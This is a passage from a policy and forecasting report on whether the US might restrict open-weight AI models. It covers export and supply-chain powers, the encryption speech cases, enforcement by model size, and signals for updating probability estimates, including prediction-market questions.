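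After emergency powers proved insufficient, Congress passed a law in 2024 that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the American business or lose access to American app stores and hosting companies. The Supreme Court upheld it in January 2025. The ruling would help defend a law against hosting Chinese models, but the court relied on the danger that China could obtain data about millions of American users. That danger applies much more to DeepSeek's app than to a copy of its weights on an American server.

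### The supply-chain power used against Kaspersky

The Commerce Department has a programme for information and communications technology from countries it regards as adversaries. According to Just Security, the department could use it to bar American companies from hosting Chinese models or passing requests to Chinese services. That would be degree 4, and it wouldn't require a new law.

The department has used the programme in two ways that could serve as precedents. In June 2024 it prohibited the antivirus products of one company, Kaspersky, because Russian law could force the company to help Russia's intelligence services. A similar order could name Moonshot. In January 2025 it issued a rule on connected vehicles that covered a whole category of technology from any supplier under Chinese or Russian jurisdiction. A similar rule could cover all Chinese models above some level of ability,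 or only certain uses of them.

The evidence against Kaspersky doesn't apply easily to model weights. Kaspersky could reach its customers' machines through regular updates, as Huawei might through its equipment, but Moonshot has no such access to a downloaded copy of Kimi K3. The department would have to show that the published file was itself unsafe, for instance because attackers could easily hijack agents built on it. CAISI's tests of DeepSeek's models provide some such evidence, which is why Just Security recommends that the government test models before restricting them.

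This programme also rests on emergency economic powers, so the exemption for informational materials could limit it too. A rule against selling a hosting service would be legally safer than one against importing the file. Stout likewise judges that restrictions on services and transactions have the best chance in court. The programme is aimed at foreign adversaries, so it cannot be used against Meta or Mistral. It is still the existing power most likely to support a de facto ban on Chinese open-weight models.

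### What the government can refuse to buy

The government has more freedom when it acts as a customer. Homeland Security used a 2018 purchasing law for its order against DeepSeek, so nobody had to settle whether weights are speech. Purchasing rules can also spread standards beyond government. Just Security cites a federal guideline on protecting sensitive information that began as advice and later became a condition of defence contracts. The same could happen with a standard for testing AI models.

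A case about Anthropic shows how far officials can take this power before a court rules against them. After a dispute with the company in early 2026, Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared it a supply-chain risk. They told every federal agency to stop using its products permanently and forbade defence contractors to do any business with it, even for non-military work. At a hearing in July, Judge Rita Lin said the government's position seemed to conflict with the First Amendment. She later found the measures illegal and baseless, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the government's evidence as "slim". At the time of the ruling, a separate case about another purchasing rule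 was still before an appeals court in Washington.

A rule against Chinese models in defence work would be easier to defend in court, because the government has published tests of those models and wouldn't be punishing an American company for its opinions. But if officials also told contractors to stop using Qwen in their private business, they would repeat the part of the Anthropic order that reached furthest beyond government work.

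### What the encryption cases decided

In the 1990s, American export rules treated encryption software much like weapons. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to share its source code and a paper about it. The State Department refused permission for both.

Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, recounts Bernstein's case. The district court ruled for Bernstein. It treated both source code, which programmers write and read, and object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs, as protected speech. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court agreed about source code, because cryptographers use it to express ideas as mathematicians use equations, but expressly left object code undecided. The Ninth Circuit then withdrew the opinion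 so that more judges could rehear the case, and the government settled before they did. The appeals ruling therefore has no legal force, although other courts still cite it.

In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit also held that the First Amendment protects source code. It added that judges should consider what the code can do when weighing the government's reasons for regulating it. A year later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, the Second Circuit accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was partly speech but upheld an order against distributing it, because the order targeted what the program did.

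The appeals courts in these cases held that source code can be speech, but *Corley* shows that the government can still restrict it sometimes. Supporters of open weights often summarise the cases as "code is speech", which overstates the rulings. All three cases also concerned programs that people had written, whereas a model's weights are produced by training.

### Whether weights count as speech

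Rozenshtein argues that weights generally don't count as speech. Someone who knows a little Python can follow a small model's source code, but even an expert can't tell what billions of numbers mean by reading them. People publish weights mainly so that computers can run them. He draws on the legal scholar Orin Kerr's objection to *Junger*, which is that selling padlocks isn't a form of speech even though a padlock is the best possible explanation of how that padlock works.

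Mark and Scher (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *Governing AI R&D*. They think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to train and run a model, which people write and discuss, but not the weights. They compare weights to object code, which they say the Ninth Circuit denied protection. According to Rozenshtein, the court made no finding about object code, so the comparison helps the government less than Mark and Scher suggest.

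On the opposing side, Barthold (2026) argues in *AI + 1A* that Americans have a right to receive information whatever its source, and that developers make expressive choices when they select training data and set guardrails. He relies on *Moody v. NetChoice*, in which the Supreme Court extended the protection of editorial judgement to social media companies. Paradis (2024) draws on the same decision in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* and wants courts to apply strict scrutiny, their most demanding test.

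In *Intentionally Unintentional* (2025), Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison reply that a model has no intentions, so its output isn't speech and users have no right to receive it. Salib agrees that the output is nobody's protected speech but thinks the First Amendment still protects tools that help people speak or listen, such as loudspeakers, though less strongly than it protects speech. On that view, the government could restrict weights if it had a good reason and didn't go much further than necessary.

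Rozenshtein concedes that the government couldn't ban the sale of a video game, even if the game's object code isn't speech, because players have a right to use the game. He thought this argument would rarely protect weights, since most people used closed models or reached models through the cloud. The concession has since become more important, because by August 2026 most American requests on OpenRouter went to open-weight models. The companies that run the models for those users need the weights, even though the users themselves don't. The government could still argue that people have plenty of closed models to choose from.

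Mark and Scher read the First Amendment as protecting only speakers under American jurisdiction, so Moonshot probably couldn't bring a free-speech claim itself. American hosts and users would have to sue, and they would have a good precedent in *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965). In that case, the Supreme Court struck down a law under which the post office delivered communist propaganda from abroad only if the recipient asked for it.

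The government's stated reason for a ban could therefore decide the case. Just Security objects to Chinese models partly because they repeat the Communist Party's views on Tiananmen and on territorial disputes like the one over Taiwan, and it would include ideological alignment in the tests used to support a restriction. Judges would probably be very suspicious of a ban on those grounds because it would target ideas. The same ban would be much easier to defend if it were based on how easily attackers can hijack the models.

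### A licence that a court might uphold

Mark and Scher think only Congress could create a reliable licensing system for all developers. The Supreme Court now requires clear authorisation from Congress before an agency decides a question of major economic or political importance, and it has stopped deferring to agencies' interpretations of the law. Officials have sometimes looked to the Defense Production Act, which helps the government secure scarce supplies in an emergency. But weights aren't scarce, because anyone who has them can copy them.

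A flat prohibition on publishing weights (degree 6) would be the hardest rule to defend if weights are speech. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing secret documents. Mark and Scher read the case as requiring the government to show that publication would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. Courts have rarely found that it would. In 1979 a judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing what it called the secret of the hydrogen bomb, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar material. An order against publishing weights could likewise become pointless once somebody else posted the file.

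Courts are more tolerant of a licence (degree 5), provided that it has safeguards against censorship. Mark and Scher list four:

- The law sets clear standards for approving or refusing a release.
- Officials decide promptly.
- The developer can go to court.
- The government has to justify a refusal.

*A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) argues that it is unclear whether weights are speech, but that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections. This is sensible advice for a legislator, because adding the safeguards would be a much smaller burden than having a court strike down the whole law.

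The fourth safeguard conflicts with another part of Mark and Scher's plan. They want a system like drug approval, in which a company must prove that its product is safe before selling it. If weights are speech, the government would have to prove that a model was too dangerous to publish. Congress could require developers to run the tests and hand over the results while leaving the final burden of proof on the agency. Mark and Scher also note that a content-neutral rule on the time, place and manner of speech needs no such safeguards, but a court would probably not treat an agency's refusal to allow publication as that kind of rule.

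The August 2026 review framework would be a poor basis for a licence because it is secret. Courts can examine secret evidence, but the first safeguard requires a standard that the developer can know in advance.

Mark and Scher think the government could also win under the strictest test, and they cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). In that case, the Supreme Court allowed Congress to stop an American group from teaching peaceful conflict resolution to designated terrorist organisations, without proof that those organisations were about to attack. By analogy, the government wouldn't have to wait for a biological attack before restricting a model that could help with one. But the group in *Holder* planned to work directly with known terrorists, while a developer that posts weights offers them to everyone. The analogy would be stronger if tests showed that a model gave beginners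 substantial help in a laboratory. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark, 2025), which summarises the same research, includes a warning that it is a starting point and that its subject is outside the expertise of the institute team that supervised it.

Even a lawful licensing system could be too slow. The White House may take up to 90 days to review a major draft rule. The public then gets 30 to 60 days to comment, and a second White House review can take another 90 days. Together these steps can take up to 240 days, not counting the time to draft the rule and answer the comments. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 93 days behind the best closed models in December 2026. The licensing agency wouldn't repeat this process for every model, but it might have to whenever it changed its tests. Congress could avoid much of the delay by exempting the agency from White House review and giving it deadlines.

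### A model for a data centre and a model for a laptop

The reporter Tony Peng argues that a ban can't work because developers' files are "shared globally in minutes", so only law-abiding Americans would lose access. MacCarthy replies that people say the same about gun laws, and that governments still enforce bans on guns, copyright infringement and child sexual abuse material. He expects a ban to push dangerous models into the same underground markets as stolen credit cards, where ordinary companies won't go.

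How far each of them is right depends on the size of the model. Developers often store each parameter in four bits, or half a byte, to save memory. Kimi K3 has at least 2 trillion parameters, so its weights stored this way take up at least 1,000 gigabytes. The following table shows the equivalent sizes for a medium-sized and a small model, and the time needed to download each over a fast connection of one gigabit per second.

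| Model | Parameters | Memory for the weights | Download time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | At least 2 trillion | At least 1,000 GB | More than 2 hours |
| GLM-5.3 | 320 billion | 160 GB | 21 minutes |
| Small version of Llama 3 | 8 billion | 4 GB | 32 seconds |

Almost anyone with a good internet connection could download Kimi K3, but few could run it. It needs a server with about eight data-centre chips, which costs hundreds of thousands of dollars. Most users would have to rent a server or pay a company that hosts the model, so a rule barring American cloud companies from running it would stop most American use. A criminal could rent machines in another country, but would have to find a willing supplier and would leave a record of payment.

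The small Llama model fits on an ordinary laptop and, once downloaded, runs without a cloud provider or an internet connection. The government could tell Hugging Face to remove the model and companies to stop using it, and most would obey. But nobody could find the private copies without searching people's computers.

Rules for cloud providers would work less well against GLM-5.3 than against Kimi K3, even though officials have more reason to fear GLM-5.3's hacking. GLM-5.3 is among the best open-weight models at hacking but isn't especially large. It doesn't fit on an ordinary computer, but it does fit on a few data-centre chips or a high-memory workstation, which a small company or a well-funded gang could keep in an office where no cloud provider would see it.

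Small models also improve, as NTIA's comparison of Llama models showed in 2024. An ability that needs a data centre today may need only a workstation in a year or two. A ban on hosting could delay the spread of a dangerous ability and give defenders time to fix software, but only until a small enough model had the same ability.

MacCarthy's comparison with copyright works if the aim is to change what most companies do, because copyright law has made it normal for businesses to pay for software even though piracy continues. It works much less well if the aim is to stop a single attacker, who needs only one copy. An imperfect ban could therefore achieve most of what a government wants if its worry is dependence on China, but not if its worry is a biological attack.

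### Hosts, clouds and Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

Officials would start with the companies that make large models easy to use. The Manhattan Institute names Amazon, Microsoft, Together AI and Fireworks AI among those able to offer Chinese open-weight models. Each has an American legal department and many customers who don't want trouble with the government, so they would probably remove Chinese models from their catalogues within weeks of a clear order.

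It would be harder to stop a customer from renting an empty machine and loading the weights onto it. A cloud company could compare customers' files with known copies of a banned model, but even a small change to the weights produces a file that no longer matches. To enforce a wider rule, the government would have to make customers declare which models they run or make cloud companies inspect what customers are doing. Businesses that rent machines to keep their data private would object strongly to inspection.

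Licence terms could give the government another way to pressure hosts. According to Just Security, Kimi K3's licence requires companies that sell access to models and have more than $20 million in annual revenue to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot. If the Treasury sanctioned Moonshot, large American hosts could no longer sign that agreement, unless a court decided that the exemption for informational materials protected it. Sanctioning Zhipu in the same way would do little against GLM-5.2, because the model's MIT licence doesn't require hosts to deal with Zhipu.

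Hugging Face is the most obvious place to stop downloads. On 3 September 2026 Nvidia confirmed that it was buying the company for $12.93 billion and promised to keep the site open, The Next Web reported. The purchase would give the leading supplier of the chips that run open-weight models control of the main public repository for them.

This could make it easier for officials to get a single model removed. Nvidia needs export licences from the Commerce Department to sell its most advanced chips in many countries, so it would have a strong reason to agree if officials quietly asked it to remove a dangerous model. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 at the government's request without a published order, even though it had less to lose by refusing than Nvidia would. Users might never learn why a model had disappeared, and a court couldn't review a decision that Nvidia described as its own.

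Nvidia would have more reason to fight a ban on all Chinese models, since it sells chips to the companies that run them and led the industry letter against restrictions. It could also pay for a long lawsuit, which Hugging Face might not have managed alone. If Nvidia lost, Americans could still download Chinese models from ModelScope, a site similar to Hugging Face that Alibaba runs from China. A court order against Hugging Face wouldn't apply to ModelScope, though American companies would mostly stay away from it.

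## What the cases have in common, and which signals to trust

Governments have restricted closed models over their capabilities and Chinese models over who made them. By early December 2026, no government had told developers in general to stop publishing weights. The events that would do most to change that are an official test showing that an open-weight model matches a closed model the US government held back, and a major attack that investigators trace to downloaded weights. Threats and leaks have been much less reliable signals.

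### The cases compared

The degrees in the following table apply only to open-weight models and run from 1 (a duty to test or disclose) to 6 (a general ban on publishing weights).

| Case | Ground | Degree sought or considered | Degree reached | What tipped the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTIA report, 2024 | Dangerous capability | Up to 6 | None | Thin evidence, with the burden of proof on those who wanted limits |
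| California's SB 1047 and New York's RAISE Act | Dangerous capability | Close to 5 | 1, in milder laws | The two governors |
| Export rule, January 2025 | Dangerous capability and rivals' access | None, though closed weights needed a licence | None | The exclusion for published material |
| Review framework, August 2026 | Hacking ability | 1, which officials may still add | None | A wish to support American open models |
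| Dispute over Chinese models, 2025–26 | Theft, users' security, hacking | 1 to 4 | None over theft | Industry protest and fear of Beijing's reaction |
| Order on DeepSeek, 2026 | Data security | 2 | 2 | An existing purchasing law |
| Hawley's import ban, 2025 | Helping a rival | 4, possibly 6 | None | No cosponsors |
| House report, November 2026 | Security and dependence | 2, partly 4 | None so far | Still before Congress |
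| China's draft export controls | Misuse and loss of technology | 5 in form | None yet; about 1 if licences stay automatic | Beijing's interest in spreading its models |
| EU AI Act | Large-scale harm | 1, plus a power over single models that is close to 5 | 1 | The Commission hasn't used the power |

Officials who worried about what AI models can do drafted rules for every developer, then usually exempted models with published weights or required only disclosure. When the concern was China, officials didn't target American developers, and their restrictions went no further than government purchasing.

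The likely reason is that the alternatives would have hurt American companies. A rule based on capability would bind Meta and Nvidia, whose open releases the White House wants to encourage, and a hosting ban would hurt American start-ups and cloud companies. Limits on what agencies buy hurt these companies much less. The DeepSeek order is the only American measure in the table that went beyond degree 1.

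In these cases, concern about one country's models never became a rule about open models in general. American officials who attacked Moonshot took care to praise open models, and the House committees that wanted Chinese models out of government also wanted public money for American ones. Hawley's bill came closest, because its ban on exporting AI technology to China could stop Meta from posting weights on a public site, but that looks like a side effect of loose drafting.

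China's draft could become the first real exception if officials stopped granting licences automatically. A measure prompted by worry about Chinese technology leaving the country would then become a general limit on publishing powerful models.

The EU is a different kind of exception, because its law already lets officials act against a single open-weight model over the risks it poses, wherever it was developed.

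The American measures that took effect quickly each needed one signature and no new law. Lutnick's letter about Fable 5 and Homeland Security's order on DeepSeek both named their targets and relied on existing statutes. An American restriction on open weights would therefore probably begin as an order about a named model or developer, rather than as a general licensing law, which would need far more people to agree.

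Older technologies offer a rough base rate. According to the Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea*, Washington talked about banning strong encryption in the 1990s and Bitcoin around 2021, but banned neither outright. The government did control encryption exports for years, though, and it refused Daniel Bernstein permission to share his encryption program, which was close to degree 5 on this report's scale. Counting only outright bans would miss the restrictions that programmers faced.

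### Seven signals that should raise an estimate

Unless otherwise noted, the signals below concern a restriction at degree 5 or higher in the United States. They are ranked by how much each should change an estimate of how likely such a restriction is, and by how early and clearly outsiders could see the signal. A grave attack would change the estimate most, but a test finding ranks first because investigators may never trace an attack to a model.

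| Signal | What would count | What would not |
|---|---|---|
| Government test finding | CAISI or its British counterpart reports that an open-weight model matches Fable 5, Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6 | A developer's own score |
| Grave attack | A government says attackers ran a downloaded model, and the attack killed people or did at least $500 million in damage | A campaign run through a developer's paid service |
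| Statutory text | A committee approves a bill that counts publishing weights as deployment and lets an official forbid it | The same definition with only reporting duties attached |
| Draft export rule | The Commerce Department publishes a proposal to control published weights | A draft that circulates inside the administration |
| Federal review | Officials announce that the review covers open models | A remark that they are considering it |
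| End of open releases | DeepSeek or Moonshot withholds its flagship for six months and cites risk or an official order | One model that a company keeps private for revenue |
| Coordinated limits | A joint American and Chinese text sets a threshold for publishing weights | An agreement to hold more talks |

#### A test finding

The US government restricted Fable 5 and asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6 because of what the models could do. If CAISI found that an open-weight model could do the same things, officials would have to act or explain why a company could release for free the capabilities that companies hadn't been free to sell. Such a finding is the kind of trigger NTIA recommended in 2024.

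GLM-5.3 was nearly such a case. It roughly matched Mythos Preview at writing exploits, and no public US restriction followed. But Anthropic had limited Mythos Preview voluntarily, so officials had no earlier decision of their own to defend. The lack of a restriction is still a reason not to treat a test finding as decisive.

The models the government restricted came out in June 2026, so an open-weight model would match them between October 2026 and January 2027 if the lag is four to seven months. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests that limits on chips and distillation could stretch the lag to nine months, which would move the date to about March 2027. The wait could be even longer for hacking. Tencent cut back the hacking functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, and Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro,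 according to Ding and Anderson.

#### A grave attack

Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* argues that a ban will come only after the first serious harm. The blog's author, who describes himself as neutral on open weights, thinks the public hates preparing for threats but loves reacting to them, and cites 9/11 and Covid. He expects criminals to use open-weight models to do billions of dollars in damage, after which "everyone will panic and ban open-weights AI". He thinks two deaths in an AI-assisted anthrax attack would be enough to bring about a ban.

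He acknowledges the main weakness of this argument. Biological attacks are rare and AI improves quickly, so a catastrophic attack might come without a smaller one first as a warning.

Events in autumn 2026 also give reason to doubt that just any visible attack would lead to a ban. In October the security company CrowdStrike said hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries, Ding and Anderson report. Even after the attacks on South Korean banks, the House committees didn't ask for a ban on publishing weights. An attack should therefore count as this strong a signal only if it does severe harm, and the table's $500 million threshold comes from SB 1047's definition of a critical harm.

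The model's origin would matter too. An attack with a Chinese model would mainly raise the chance of a ban on hosting Chinese models (degree 4). If the attackers used a model from Meta or Nvidia, officials could not blame China, and a rule for all developers would become more likely.

#### Text in bills and rules

Legal definitions are often a better signal than a sponsor's speech. California's SB 53 and the Hawley and Blumenthal bill already count publishing weights as deployment, but neither lets an official refuse a release. The signal to watch for is a bill or law that combines that definition with a power to forbid deployment.

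The FRONTIER Act deserves a close reading for this reason. In *AI #179 Part 2*, the blogger thezvi gave a first impression of the July text, which he hadn't studied in full, and noted an emergency shutdown authority and a licensing scheme that applied only to companies with very large revenue and AI spending. Another early reader had concluded that the bill would not kill open-source AI but that the regulator could move the thresholds. If both are right, the bill would go beyond the disclosure and audits in the reported rewrite, and the regulator could later extend it to more developers of open models.

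thezvi finds the complaint about movable thresholds unreasonable. A law can't deal with catastrophic risks, he argues, if it also promises that anyone may post any open model whatever officials decide. He is right that the two aims conflict. For a forecaster, though, the critics have identified the right clause to watch, because a regulator can change a threshold without another vote in Congress.

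A draft export rule on published weights would be at least as serious a signal as a test finding. Officials would be unlikely to give up the exclusion for published software and risk a free-speech lawsuit unless they meant to restrict open releases. It ranks lower only because it would come late and because a published rule can still fail, as the January 2025 export rule did.

#### Federal review of open models

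Reviewing open models before release would be only degree 1, and voluntary at first. It would matter because officials would have a procedure and staff for examining a model before anyone could copy it. If a result alarmed them, they would only need to ask the developer to wait, as they asked OpenAI.

This signal is of little use for predicting limits on Chinese models. Joseph Hoefer, the lobbyist who explained the exemption to Axios, described those limits as "an access and procurement fight" that officials were negotiating separately.

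#### A large developer stops publishing

The newest evidence on this signal is a policy DeepSeek published on 3 December, which covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026). TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) presents the policy as a set of conditions for future releases.

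DeepSeek's policy sorts unreleased models into three levels and assesses publishing weights separately from offering a model through a website or API. The top level, L3, covers a model that equals or exceeds the leading reference models in one of the risk areas, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026). DeepSeek won't publish the weights of an L3 model unless an internal analysis documents a safety margin between the remaining risk and the company's red line. It can also delay the release, substitute another version or remove the dangerous ability.

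The policy would probably have blocked few of DeepSeek's releases so far. V4-Pro was at least five months behind the best closed models at hacking, so it would not have reached L3 in that area if DeepSeek used those models as its reference. DeepSeek also judges its own safety margin. But the policy gives the company a stated reason to withhold its first model that catches up.

If DeepSeek and Moonshot both stopped publishing model weights, a ban on hosting Chinese models would become less urgent and an American licence would become more effective. That should lower the estimated probability of a hosting ban and modestly raise that of a general licence.

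#### Coordinated American and Chinese limits

An agreement between Washington and Beijing would remove the best practical objection to limiting the release of open weights, that developers in other countries would keep publishing them. It would probably be the strongest of the seven signals. It comes last because neither government has announced any commitment on open weights, and because the agreement might be published at the same time as the restriction and so give no warning.

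### Signals against a ban

Public funding for open models is the clearest signal against a general restriction. A government that pays for computing power so that developers can publish American models is unlikely to ban them from doing so. The Manhattan Institute's proposed antitrust exemption would go further, because companies would have to release open models regularly to keep it. If Congress passed either measure, estimates for degrees 5 and 6 should fall.

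The same measures could make degree 4 more likely by supplying substitutes for Chinese models. A forecaster who treats support for open models as evidence against every kind of ban will misjudge the Chinese case.

A leading closed laboratory might also release a powerful open-weight model to please the administration, as State of AI predicted. The strong version of that prediction requires a model at or near the frontier and an explicit appeal to American competitiveness or national strategy. OpenAI's gpt-oss doesn't qualify because it was a tier below the frontier. Traders on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, gave a similar prediction a 15 percent chance in February 2026, according to Mantic's copy of the figure.

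More business users would also make a ban less likely, because those users lobby. PYMNTS's *Trump AI Restrictions Spur Shift Toward Open-Source Models* (2026) reported that the June limits on closed models had increased companies' interest in open ones. According to the Atlantic Council, nearly half of the founders surveyed in the start-ups' July letter said their products used open-weight models. The survey covered the coalition's own network, so the share among all start-ups is probably lower.

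Two developments would be stronger evidence than any of this. An appeals court could hold that weights are protected speech, or that they count as informational materials under the emergency-powers law, which would make a ban harder to impose. A laboratory trial could also find that a current open-weight model gave beginners no useful help with a weapon, which would weaken the reason for a ban.

### How to update an estimate

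Suppose the chance of an American restriction at degree 5 or higher is 3 percent in a given year. That number and the factors below are illustrative, not measured.

A signal's factor is how many times more often it appears in years that lead to a ban than in years that don't. A signal that appears in 60 percent of the years that lead to a ban and 15 percent of the other years has a factor of 4. To apply the factor, a forecaster divides the probability of a ban by the probability of no ban to get the odds, multiplies the odds by the factor, and converts the result back to a probability.

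| Step | Odds of a ban | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate | 0.03 ÷ 0.97 = 0.031 | 3% |
| After a test finding (factor 4) | 0.124 | 11% |
| After a grave attack as well (factor 6) | 0.742 | 43% |

The last column is the odds divided by one plus the odds, so 0.742 becomes 0.742 ÷ 1.742. Multiplying the probability instead of the odds by 4 and then by 6 would give 72 percent. With a starting estimate of 5 percent, that method would give 120 percent, which is impossible.

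Signals against a ban have factors below 1. If Congress funded American open models after the test finding, and that halved the odds, the estimate would fall from 11 percent to about 6. An estimate for a fixed deadline should also fall as months pass without new signals, because a 3 percent chance over a year is about 1.5 percent over six months.

#### Why related signals count for less

Raising the estimate from 11 to 43 percent assumes that the attack still multiplies the odds of a ban by 6 once the forecaster knows about the test finding. The right factor is probably smaller, because the 11 percent already reflects part of the evidence the attack provides. Criminals want models that do well in CAISI's tests, so an attack is more likely after such a finding whether or not a ban follows.

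Invented frequencies make the size of the error visible.

| What happens in the year | Years that lead to a ban | Other years | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test finding | 60% | 15% | 4 |
| Grave attack | 30% | 5% | 6 |
| Both, if unrelated | 18% | 0.75% | 24 |
| Both, if attacks mostly follow test findings | 27% | 3% | 9 |

In the last row, the two signals together have a factor of 9, which raises the estimate from 3 percent to about 22 percent. Multiplying their separate factors, 4 for the test finding and 6 for the attack, would roughly double that estimate by treating the signals as unrelated. Once the test finding is known, the attack multiplies the odds by only 2.25 (9 divided by 4).

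The same caution applies to events that follow an attack. Within weeks, Congress might hold hearings, officials might extend their review to open models, and a developer might withhold its next release, all in reaction to the attack. A forecaster who multiplied in a separate factor for the attack and for each reaction would count the attack four times. It is safer to estimate how likely the whole group of events would be with and without a coming ban.

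News reports overlap in this way too. Axios published an anonymous source's claim about regular lobbying for a ban, and a few days later Uren's Lawfare column repeated it and credited Axios, so both articles rely on the same person for that claim.

### Threats, leaks and the false alarm of July 2026

On 24 July, after Kratsios accused Moonshot of theft and Bessent threatened sanctions, Uren wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (2026) that the administration "seems certain to add some Chinese technology companies to the Entity List". He opposed an outright ban, so he was not predicting what he wanted to happen. He concluded from what he called a strong, coordinated signal by the two senior officials that they had settled their internal debate.

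The administration backed away within about two weeks, and the next additions to the list, in November, were over chips. Uren's prediction was at best half right, because the additions included an Alibaba subsidiary but he had expected listings that would protect American investment in frontier models. He was more accurate about Beijing. He said it was weighing export limits on open-weight models, and the ministries published a draft in October.

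Information available in June gave reason to doubt Washington's threat. Malay Mail (2026) reported that the long pause in new listings even covered Chinese companies that officials had planned to list for supplying Russian drones recovered in Poland. Kevin Kurland, a former Commerce official, said trade policy was "overshadowing the use of a critical national security tool". A committee's approval hadn't put DeepSeek on the list, so a post by the Treasury secretary was weak evidence that new entries were coming.

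The press reported that officials were weighing nine measures against Chinese models in 2025 and 2026. By early December, only limits on federal use had produced a binding rule, the DeepSeek order, which officials signed without announcing it. ExecutiveGov dates the order to the day Uren's column appeared, but the government didn't publish it until October.

Threats are poor evidence that a ban is coming because officials make them whether or not a ban follows. A threat can win concessions from Beijing or frighten companies away from a model even if no one carries it out. If officials threatened a ban in 90 percent of the years that led to one and 60 percent of the others, a threat would multiply the odds of a ban by 1.5, raising a 3 percent estimate to about 4.4 percent.

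Another problem with leaks is that people inside a dispute often talk to reporters to influence it. Someone who wants to stop a measure can make it sound imminent so that industry will protest. If the protest works, as it apparently did in July, no ban will follow, even if the leak accurately described a serious plan. Opinion pieces mostly reinterpret the same public facts, so they add little unless the writer has read a text that others haven't.

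Officials' statements deserve more weight when they name the company, the legal power and the date. Bessent named neither a company nor a date. A Manifold question about further government directives against AI developers uses a stricter test, which Mantic reproduces. Under that test, threats, proposals and draft rules don't count, and only a binding action that officials have issued does, even if they later withdraw it. That is a sensible way to decide whether a ban has happened, but a published draft should still be treated as some evidence that one is coming.

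### What forecasting sites have asked

Several sites have posted questions about limits on AI models, but most received few answers, and their wording rarely matches what governments have considered.

Polymarket, a real-money betting site, has the most relevant wording, which Orrery's *US government bans an open source AI model in 2026?* reproduces. The market resolves Yes only if the federal government takes formal action intended to ban the general public in the United States from getting or using at least one open-source model. Removing a model from a single channel, such as Hugging Face, isn't enough. A temporary ban would count, as would one that had not yet taken effect. The DeepSeek order doesn't qualify because it covers only agencies and contractors.

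The question traded at 17 percent on 15 July, the day before Moonshot announced Kimi K3. With 169 days left, that equals a constant risk of about 33 percent a year, far above the illustrative 3 percent for degree 5. The question also covers a broad ban on one Chinese model, which is more likely than a general licence. People had traded only $262 in total, so a single bettor could have set the price.

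Another Polymarket question, on whether the government would remove public access to a major Chinese model in 2026, stood at 22 percent in early July, with about $25 traded, according to Orrery's *US Government removes public access to a major Chinese AI model*. A more active market, covered in Orrery's *US Government removes public access to another major AI model in 2026?*, stood at 44 percent on 4 July, days after Lutnick lifted the controls on Fable 5.

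Mantic's *By March 2026, will 3+ prominent US politicians advocate for banning open-weight* copies a Manifold question about what politicians say. For a Yes, at least three politicians had to publicly call for a ban on AI they named as open-weight or open-source, not just for regulation. Only current or former presidents, vice-presidents, governors and members of Congress, and presidential or vice-presidential nominees, counted. One trader said he became less confident of a Yes because Meta's Llama 4 had failed and he expected OpenAI's open model to have reasonably effective safety features. Both reasons are sensible, because politicians have less to complain about when a model is weak or well protected.

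The other questions are Metaculus' *Will the US or California require licenses to train large AI models* (2023) and *Before 2028, will powerful open-source AI be regulated more tightly than closed-source*, RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the United States government implement new or expanded export controls* (2025), and two markets on DeepSeek listed by Struct. The table's results for closed questions follow from the questions' wording and the events this report describes.

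| Question | Forecast | Participation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licences to train large models, US or California, before 2026 | 10% | 43 forecasters | No |
| DeepSeek's models banned for most Americans by 31 March 2025 | None recorded | 918 traders, $547,000 | No |
| The same by 30 June 2025 | None recorded | 534 traders, $162,000 | No |
| Three prominent politicians call for a ban by March 2026 | 37% in October 2025 | 52 traders, play money | Closed 31 March 2026 |
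| New US export controls on frontier AI development by 31 July 2026 | None recorded | Not recorded | Apparently No |
| US bans an open-source model in 2026 | 17% on 15 July 2026 | $262 | No qualifying ban by early December |
| New US law regulates powerful open-source AI more tightly than closed before 2028 | 25% in October 2024 | 10 forecasters | Open |

The RAND question shows how much wording can matter. It covered export controls on frontier models, their weights or the computing used to train them, and the government imposed such a control on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. But the question excluded controls on a single company, so the year's most dramatic American restriction apparently didn't count.

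Only the last question in the table is about openness itself. Ten people answered it, long before the events of 2026, so its 25 percent forecast deserves little weight. The question could also resolve Yes on a law much milder than a licensing requirement, if that law treated open models more strictly than closed ones.

Anyone writing a question about degree 5 would have to ask whether, by a given date, a binding federal measure will prohibit developers, regardless of nationality, from publishing the weights of some general-purpose models or require them to get permission first. They would also have to specify whether an informal request counts, such as the one that led OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6.
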